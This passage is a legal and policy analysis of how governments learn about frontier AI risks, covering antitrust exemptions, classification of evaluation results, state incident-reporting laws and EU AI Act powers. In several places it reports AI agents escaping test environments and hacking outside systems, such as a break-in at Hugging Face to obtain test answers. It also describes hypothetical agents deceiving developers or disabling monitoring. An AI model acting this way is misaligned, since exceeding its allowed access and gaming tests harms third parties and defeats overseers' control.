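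The fear of antitrust liability is much more reasonable when companies discuss slowing development. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slower development. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued them in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs say a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to each company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking for regulation.

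The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to do something, and their leaders' public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement. Even if the suit fails, it shows how quickly such statements can lead to litigation.

Others suspect that the companies want an exemption for commercial reasons. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worries that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption would let existing ones cooperate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

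Companies have used safety as a pretext before. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards group's meeting with new members to stop the group from approving plastic conduit, which they called a fire hazard. This is a good reason to keep any antitrust exemption narrow, although it doesn't show that AI developers are insincere. However, antitrust law is a poor excuse for telling the government nothing, because it has never stopped a company from reporting its own test results.

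### Proposed safe harbors

Amodei asked the government either to mediate safety discussions between developers or to issue a "narrow waiver" for some of them. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work. Companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has said "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt them.

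Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose an exemption, but many would welcome guidance or prompt business review letters. One warns that letting agencies weigh safety against competition could lead them to consider many other social goals. Guidance is easier to correct than a statute, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs like the ones in California.

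Felstead discusses two possible statutes. The first would amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees that courts will judge joint research contracts under the rule of reason. If companies notify the government of a joint project, the Act limits any damages they owe to actual losses. The Act probably covers joint safety tests but not pauses, so Felstead suggests extending it to pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to specific dangers.

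The second is the Law Reform Institute's draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. Modeled on CISA 2015, it would exempt from antitrust law exchanges of "information or assistance" meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a frontier model risk. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Unlike CISA 2015, the draft clearly covers a biological test result. A promise to stop training probably does not count as "assistance".

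The Institute's draft would be more useful to officials if it protected only companies that send the government a copy of what they tell one another. The government would then learn about dangers that the Frontier Model Forum's members can now keep among themselves. Congress should consider pauses in a separate bill, since opposition like Hawley's could otherwise also defeat the protection for sharing information.

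## Deciding what to classify and who may read it

Officials who hold a worrying test result may want to classify it, which protects it from public records requests but leaves fewer people able to act on it. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets four conditions:

1. An official with the authority to classify information makes the decision.
2. The US government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone else produce it.
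3. The information concerns one of eight listed subjects, such as intelligence sources, weapons of mass destruction, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
4. The official expects disclosure to damage national security and can describe how.

The classification level depends on the expected damage to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Officials must leave information unclassified if they significantly doubt that it needs classifying. Officials also can't classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

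### When classification reaches a company's knowledge

A test showing that a model can disable a power grid easily meets the third condition and probably the fourth. But the second condition protects developers. If the company ran the test with its own staff and money, the result belongs to the company, however dangerous it is.

A 1995 White House order defined "control" as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and the 2009 order kept that definition. No agency originated the developer's result, so a copy in an agency's files probably doesn't put the result under the government's control. Similarly, under the government's security rules for contractors, information that a company develops by itself is eligible for classification only if it incorporates classified information the company had already received, or if the government first acquires a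 proprietary interest in it.

Whether a score can be classified can therefore depend on who ran the test. If OpenAI runs a hacking test on its own model, its record of the result is a private document. If the NSA runs the same test on the same model, the government has produced the result and can classify it. Results from a test that a developer runs under contract for the Pentagon would also meet the second condition.

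### Nuclear secrets and secret patents

Congress went much further with nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on how to design, make or use these weapons are Restricted Data from the moment anyone creates them, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. No official has to decide to classify the data, so lawyers call them "born secret". They stay Restricted Data unless the government removes them from the category.

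This rule may already reach AI companies. If a model trained on public physics papers works out a missing step in a bomb design, its answer is arguably Restricted Data as soon as the model produces it. A developer that tests for this ability on its own risks creating secrets it has no permission to hold. Anthropic has worked on such tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal. Biology has no equivalent rule, so a model's instructions for making a pathogen are not born secret.

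In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government applied the born-secret rule even to an article that the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The article explained how a hydrogen bomb works, and a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered the magazine *The Progressive* not to publish it. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it could help a country build a bomb sooner. Six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case and the magazine published the article, so no appeals court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

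The government won that order under a specific statute, in a case about an extremely dangerous subject, and the order became useless once someone else published the information. A law classifying AI research would face the same difficulties. Mark and Scher conclude that courts would treat it as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, and would presume it unconstitutional unless the government proved a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They still see the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent. But in 1946 the American government controlled most knowledge of how to build atomic bombs, whereas companies and universities in many countries know how to train AI models. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights. A law against releasing dangerous weights would therefore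 be easier to defend than one against publishing research.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can also restrict purely private knowledge, but only after someone applies for a patent. If a defense agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, the government can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. Developers can avoid the Act by keeping a training method as a trade secret, and the Act does not cover test scores because they are not inventions.

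### How one result becomes part of a classified document

Suppose a developer tells CAISI that an unreleased model took over the pumps of a simulated water plant in six of ten attempts by exploiting a flaw in common control software. CAISI passes the unclassified report to the NSA, which knows from intercepted messages that a foreign military unit is looking for a way into the same software. An NSA analyst combines the two facts in an assessment and has to classify it, because it reveals what the agency intercepted.

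Officials can classify a combination of unclassified facts if it reveals a connection that the separate facts do not, and if that connection meets the order's other conditions. For example, a list of every plant that uses the flawed software might qualify when combined with the model's success rate.

The developer's own report stays unclassified, and the company can still tell its board or the public about the score in it unless an agreement or export law prevents it. Agencies mark each paragraph of a classified document separately, so the score should keep its unclassified marking even inside a Top Secret assessment. But an official who has read the assessment has to remember which source each fact came from, and the easiest way to avoid a mistake is to discuss none of them.

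Briefing the company has a similar effect. An engineer who learns about the foreign unit and then writes "fix this first, they are looking for it" in the company's chat system has put classified information on a computer that isn't approved for it. Some developers may prefer a one-line unclassified request to fix the flaw quickly.

### Who can read the assessment

Reading classified information normally takes a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information for one's work. The rules differ for the people who might want this assessment:

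| Reader | What the reader needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineer | A clearance, a sponsor and a need to know | Clearances normally go only to US citizens |
| Member of Congress | No clearance, but usually a seat on a relevant committee | Aides need clearances, and the executive branch may brief only a few people |
| State official | A federal sponsor and usually a Secret clearance | The assessment may be Top Secret |
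| Allied government | A security agreement and a US decision to release it | Intelligence often carries a marking that bars foreigners |

A 2010 order on sharing classified information with states and companies lets a governor receive it without a background investigation. The state's AI specialists do need one, so the governor may have to judge a technical warning without being able to show it to them.

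An engineer needs a sponsor to apply for a clearance, either a government agency or a company that already has one. Investigators then check the engineer's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, which often takes months. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance. Foreigners can get limited access in rare cases, generally no higher than Secret. Frontier developers recruit many researchers from abroad, so the person who best understands a model may not be allowed to read the government's assessment of it.

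A company that wants to keep classified documents also needs its own clearance. Its senior managers must qualify, and officials examine whether foreign investors could influence it. An approved safe is enough for Secret papers, but the most sensitive intelligence must stay in a SCIF, a specially built room where phones are banned. A company without such a room can send cleared staff to a government building to read. Testing a frontier model at that level is much harder, because the weights and the computers that run them must be in an approved environment too.

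Under the order's emergency exception, an agency head can give classified information to people without clearances in response to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. If the foreign unit were about to attack, the NSA could warn the plant's operators immediately. The exception would not help if the threat were serious but months away.

### The classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409 makes the process for measuring a model's hacking ability secret. Under its Federal Register text, officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer might not hear about an assessment at all, or it could learn that it has a covered frontier model without learning the model's score, which tasks the model passed or where the threshold lies.

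Christopher Koopman, who leads the Abundance Institute, objects that companies can't see or contest the benchmark. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes him as writing, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label itself imposes no duty, but after the government's restrictions on Anthropic in June, a developer has reason to fear what might follow from it.

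Executive Order 13526 offers such a developer little help. It encourages people with authorized access to information to challenge its classification, but a developer that has never seen the threshold has no such access. Anyone can ask an agency to review whether a document still needs to be classified, but the developer would probably have released its model long before the review and any appeal ended.

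The unpublished framework that accompanies the benchmark may not make the threshold much clearer. According to Mills, it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. It excludes open models, however capable they are. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results but leaves less time to respond to problems before release.

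The government has good reason to keep the test tasks secret, partly because foreign hackers could learn from them which flaws the NSA knows about. The reasons for hiding the threshold are weaker. A large developer can estimate the threshold from the answers it gets about several models, which a newcomer with one model can't do. Other parts of the government test dangerous abilities more openly. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a test of risks from AI in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

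The director of the NSA also decides which models meet the standard that the NSA helps set. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outsider can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, with government agencies making the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and take no money from developers, but they do take money from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they were checking. A second group of experts with access to the tasks would still be an improvement.

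### Whether CAISI now publishes less

A June 2026 report in The Wall Street Journal prompted Senator Budd's letter about CAISI's publications. Gizmodo's summary of that report names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who told the center to stop publishing. In November the Associated Press wrote that the center "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)).

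The official record doesn't support so broad a claim. CAISI, which the Commerce Department renamed CAISSI in the fall, has published several items since June:

| Date (2026) | Publication | What it reveals about American models |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model | Names GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 as comparisons |
| July 23 | Joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3, another Chinese model | Its text gives results for unnamed models |
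| After August 14 | Item on GLM-5.3, also Chinese | Not the subject |
| Later in the year | Guidance on incidents and a draft on measuring how much AI helps its users | General methods |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives detailed results for the Chinese model. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Four closed models had completed the whole attack in earlier tests, the best of them in six and seven of ten attempts, but the report's text does not name these models.

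CAISI seems to have kept most of its results on American models private even before the June instruction, probably in part because the companies had lent it the models in confidence. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 prerelease evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. But the latest joint prerelease test on NIST's list of the center's news dates from before June 2025, when the center was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

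So the public still gets general guidance and reports on Chinese models, but hardly anything on the American models that most worry officials. Secrecy may not be the only reason. The center has an annual budget of $10 million and no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

Classification can't explain every decision to withhold evaluation results. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's job as leading "unclassified evaluations". An unclassified result can still go unpublished for commercial or political reasons, which are harder to justify on national security grounds. UK AISI has been more open. It has published an incident report on its own test agents, which took unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

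### What secrecy gains and costs

A classified channel lets the government tell developers things it could not say otherwise. If the NSA knows how a foreign service plans to steal a company's weights, it can brief the company's cleared security staff on the method. Developers may also speak more freely about weaknesses they haven't fixed, because officials who leak classified information risk prison.

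Secrecy about dangerous research has worked before. Mark and Scher recount that in 1940, physicists in the United States voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. But the physicists were hiding one fact that their rivals had failed to discover, and AI developers rarely keep an advantage for long. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February. Anyone could download GLM-5.2, so a secret about what Opus 4.6 could do would have lost much of its value in four months.

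Nobody has shown that classification makes developers more candid, and some developers cooperated before the framework existed. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave officials early access to a cyber model that month.

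The drawbacks of classification are easier to see. A classified warning reaches fewer people and reaches them later, and outsiders can't check whether it is right. Officials also classify too much, because they can lose their careers for releasing a secret but are hardly ever punished for classifying a harmless page. Thomas Kean, who led the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the White House science office released 132 pages in September in Protect Democracy's lawsuit, with nearly everything blacked out. The public can't tell whether the redactions are lawful.

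The NSA's other work creates a conflict of interest. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying in August that it wants "access to all the models". The same article cites reports that the NSA is using a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that can use a model's hacking ability for spying has a reason to keep that ability secret, even when a public warning would help hospitals and water plants defend themselves.

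### Making classified findings usable

Officials could fix several of these problems without a new law. Executive Order 13526 already tells agencies to prepare unclassified versions, or put the secrets in a separate annex, whenever practicable. In the water plant example, the NSA could issue two sentences naming the flaw and the fix without mentioning the intercepted messages. The analyst should write them with the assessment, because a second round of review would delay a summary requested later.

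The government could also give security clearances to more of the developers' staff before an emergency. At each company, the people with clearances should include at least a security engineer, someone who knows the model's test results, and an executive who can delay a release. If only the engineer has a clearance, the engineer may know that a release is dangerous but be unable to tell the executive why. But cleared employees can't explain what they know to uncleared colleagues, and they may hesitate to criticize an agency that can take away their access.

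Time limits would matter most for test results. When officials classify something, they must choose a date or event that ends the secrecy. If they can't identify one that comes sooner, the standard period is ten years, which they can extend to 25. Even ten years is far too long for a frontier model's scores. Officials could instead declassify a score after 180 days, or as soon as a model that anyone can download matches it, unless a named official explains in writing why it must stay secret. Intelligence sources would need longer protection, so the analyst should describe them in a separate paragraph from the score.

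## Reporting laws in US states, the European Union and Britain

The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements with frontier developers, but California, New York and Illinois require developers to report their worst accidents and to summarize some internal risks. The European Union can also demand documents and test a model itself. Britain has no law aimed at frontier developers and tests their models by consent.

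| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | AI Act | None |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Generally above 10^25 | Any that a developer offers |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office | Nobody, by law |
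| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | None |
| Power to ask for more | None in the law | By making new rules | None in the law | Documents, answers and access to the model | None |
| Public records requests | Reports exempt | Reports exempt | Reports exempt | Company secrets usually protected | Company secrets usually protected |
| Whistleblower protection | Risk staff | None in the law | Risk staff | EU-wide whistleblower rules | General employment law |
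| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | Testing since 2023 |

### What the three states require

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the state laws as apparently coordinated. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* do share most of their definitions almost word for word. Each covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier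 developers" and have extra duties.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. It may redact trade secrets from both. Governments also receive nonpublic reports of critical safety incidents and nonpublic summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Its publisher, the American Enterprise Institute, is a think tank that generally favors free markets.

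#### Incidents

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and the period can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't gain time by leaving its investigation open. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

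Suppose a developer learns on January 11, 2027, that its agents escaped its control and shut down a hospital's computers, and that a patient died as a result. If the danger has passed, the company must tell New York and Illinois by January 14 and California by January 26. If the agents only copied the hospital's billing records, that would probably not count as a reportable incident in any of the three states, unless the agents had also deceived the company to get around its controls.

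The laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their fines for failing to report apply only to large developers. A startup with a very powerful model and $400 million in revenue would break all three laws by hiding a fatal accident, but would not face a fine under any of them. For any company that can be fined, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and bad publicity would probably cost more.

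#### Internal use

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A company can choose the other schedule itself in California but needs the state's agreement in New York and Illinois. No federal rule resembles this requirement.

The summaries cover only catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A company that finds its agents regularly bypassing security controls could conclude that this does not meet the threshold and leave it out. SB 53 also gives California no right to read the assessments behind the summaries.

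#### Secrecy and sharing

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. Two of the exemptions contain apparent drafting errors. New York's refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Illinois's covers whistleblower reports made under section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. Judges would probably read both provisions as intended, but legislators could easily correct them before the laws take effect in January.

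California and Illinois expressly allow officials to share incident reports with the federal government, but have no such provision for internal-use summaries. New York lets its office share both with other government bodies. A federal agency that receives either document can't rely on the state's public-records exemption, because the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies to its records. To withhold the document, the agency would usually have to argue that it is confidential business information.

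#### Whistleblowers

California and Illinois protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to a manager, the state Attorney General or a federal authority. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), published by the San Francisco Public Press, criticized late amendments that narrowed eligibility in California. An engineer who works on training and discovers a danger may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

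California protects the employees its law covers from retaliation more strongly than Illinois does. They can ask a court to stop the retaliation and can recover legal fees. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Illinois copied the ban on retaliation without these remedies. Its law sets no fine for retaliation and creates no private right to sue, so an employee would probably have to use the state's older Whistleblower Act.

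According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the core requirements of the original bill included a ban on firing employees who flag risks. The final law has no such ban, but New York's general labor law already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The labor law also covers former employees and independent contractors, whom the other two states' AI laws leave out.

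#### Audits and further rules

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiations, which *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes as heavily influenced by industry.

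Under the Illinois law, auditors will see unredacted documents, but the developer can require them to work at its offices and forbid them to take notes. State officials are entitled only to the redacted audit report that the developer must also publish, and they have no clear right to ask the auditors what they found in the redacted parts. The audit covers whether the developer complied with the law's section on frameworks and public reports, but not whether it reported incidents.

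New York can improve its reporting requirements without new legislation, because the new office can write rules and may consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident. It could, for example, give the developer 30 days to send the agents' instructions and an account of how long detection took. But the statute defines an incident, so the office would still have difficulty demanding reports of less serious events.

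### What California's law has produced so far

Only California's law is in force, and the public does not know how many reports the state has received. Developers and members of the public can file reports with the state's Office of Emergency Services through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center portal, so a company that an AI agent has broken into can report the breach itself. The office must publish anonymized totals annually, beginning on January 1, 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, the totals may have to be vague to hide who reported what.

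In the first big test of California's AI safety law, the state said that a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and those did not trigger the law either.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed an earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. He has a point about incident reports. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if, for example, a model's autonomous behavior or a critical failure of its controls demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI could still have argued that a break-in to get test answers did not increase that risk, but it would have had a harder case to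 make.

OpenAI now wants a broader law too. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face breach but would not cover an agent that disabled its own developer's monitoring. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls, but if an agent did so anyway, the new monitoring duty might not cover the incident.

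SB 53 needs clarifying for unfinished models. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If agents escape when a training run has used 8 × 10^25, the model is arguably not covered yet, even if the company plans to continue past the threshold. A finished model below the threshold is not covered, however capable it is. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited the public to comment on the definitions of frontier models and developers, and it must recommend any changes to the legislature by January 1.

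California has announced no fines under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it was complying and that the group had misread the framework. The dispute shows that enforcement can depend on how a company words its framework, because violations of a vague framework are harder to catch.

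*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, defends the law as a way to gather evidence for better policies later. It concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports, so the contributors know the subject well, but not all are disinterested.

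### The federal effort to override state laws

The Trump administration would prefer one light national standard to state laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out several ways to put pressure on the states:

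- Lawsuits. The Attorney General must create a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws.
- A list of onerous laws. The Commerce Department has 90 days to publish it. The list must include laws that may force developers to report information in a way that violates the Constitution.
- Money. States with listed laws lose access to some federal broadband funding, as far as the law allows. Agencies can consider similar conditions on other grants.
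- A federal reporting standard. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider adopting one that overrides conflicting state laws.
- Legislation. White House advisers must draft a proposal for Congress.

An executive order can't cancel a state law. Only Congress can, or an agency using a power that Congress gave it. The FCC is a surprising choice because Congress gave it power over communications by wire and radio, not over how companies test AI models. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the FCC override all state net neutrality rules after the FCC had given up its own power to regulate the subject. The FCC would probably face a similar objection here. The 90-day deadline for its proceeding starts only when Commerce publishes its list.

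The Attorney General set up the task force in January 2026, and in March the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. States have continued to regulate it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a week after the order (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025) and signed the final version on March 27 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. No court is known to have blocked any of the three frontier laws, although xAI's constitutional challenge to California's training-data law could affect them.

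#### How federal rules could replace state reports

The state laws already provide a cooperative way for federal reporting standards to take over. Each law lets state officials recognize a federal law, regulation or even guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard. If it does, violating that standard breaks state law. Illinois also requires that the federal standard mandate independent audits.

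This arrangement could help federal officials, because CAISI could publish a reporting standard with no legal force of its own and a state could enforce it against any company that opted in. But California might stop receiving reports. New York avoided this problem by requiring companies that follow the federal standard to send the state copies of their reports at the same time.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. If CAISI's agreement with a company counts as such a contract and bars the company from disclosing a joint finding, California may not be able to require the company to report it. Federal officials who want state reporting to work should include an exception for it in their agreements.

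The campaign against state reporting laws may deprive the federal government of information. As of December 2026, no federal rule requires developers to report frontier AI incidents, but three states do, and they can send the reports to federal officials. If a court struck down the state laws before Congress passed its own, federal officials would lose one of their few sources of information that a company can't simply decline to provide.

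### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore find out about a model intended for the European market while the model is still in training.

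Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than the states'. It can include serious harm to one person even if nobody lost control of the model, as well as a large privacy violation that injures nobody. The requirement to report "without undue delay" is vague, but a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Companies that sign it promise an initial report within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days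 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused.

Under the code, the developer in the hospital example would probably have to report stolen billing records by January 16, although no American state would require a report. If the agents caused a death without seriously disrupting the hospital or breaching its security, the developer would have ten days to report it under the code and three under New York law.

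#### Questions and tests

The Commission doesn't have to wait for a company to report something. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let it investigate in stages, and Article 93 lets it act on what it finds:

1. The AI Office can begin with a "structured dialogue", which may settle the matter informally.
2. The Commission can formally request documents and any additional information it needs to check compliance. The request must explain its purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.
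3. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can hire outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
4. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

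The documents that developers must keep ready include descriptions of their training methods, computing power and safety tests. An American official who wanted all of these would have to combine several powers and might need White House clearance before questioning the whole industry, whereas the Commission needs no equivalent clearance.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds access or gives misleading answers. The maximum fine for a company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission's fines are large enough that few companies would choose to pay one rather than answer its questions.

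#### Keeping what the Commission learns secret

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the AI Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only what is strictly necessary, and must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. The EU's founding treaties also forbid officials to reveal companies' secrets after they leave their jobs. The American Trade Secrets Act, by contrast, leaves out most contractors and may not apply to former employees.

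The EU's freedom of information rules are in Regulation 1049/2001. Any EU citizen or resident can request a document, and the Commission normally has 15 working days to reply. It must refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if release would harm public security, with no exception for the public interest.

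EU courts usually let the Commission presume that it can withhold the file of an ongoing investigation. They have been less protective of safety data that companies submit to get a product approved. In *PTC Therapeutics v. EMA* (2020), the EU's highest court upheld a decision to release a clinical study of a drug because the company had not shown specifically how each part of the study would help its competitors. A developer that marks its whole safety report confidential could lose for the same reason. The EU's public interest test also makes secrecy less certain than under FOIA, where a requester generally can't get a company's protected secrets by showing that the public needs them.

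### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first important test of these powers involves OpenAI and Anthropic, which both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

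The Next Web also reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as something a developer does on purpose, to collect data outside a laboratory. If agents escape by accident and break into another company's computers, that happens in the real world but doesn't fit the definition well.

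The Commission has better arguments. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face breach was already public, so the exemption shouldn't cover it. Article 55 also requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", not just its sale or use. And developers may have to notify the Commission of a model before its training ends. It would be odd for the EU to require notice of an unfinished model but disregard its escape. Still, a company could plausibly argue that the exemption keeps an unreleased model outside the law until it reaches customers.

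The Hugging Face breach happened in July, before the Commission could impose fines, so a court might overturn a penalty for reporting it late. A misleading answer to a formal request sent in the fall would be easier to punish. The Commission could therefore learn a great deal from the investigations about how the companies test their models, even if it never fines them.

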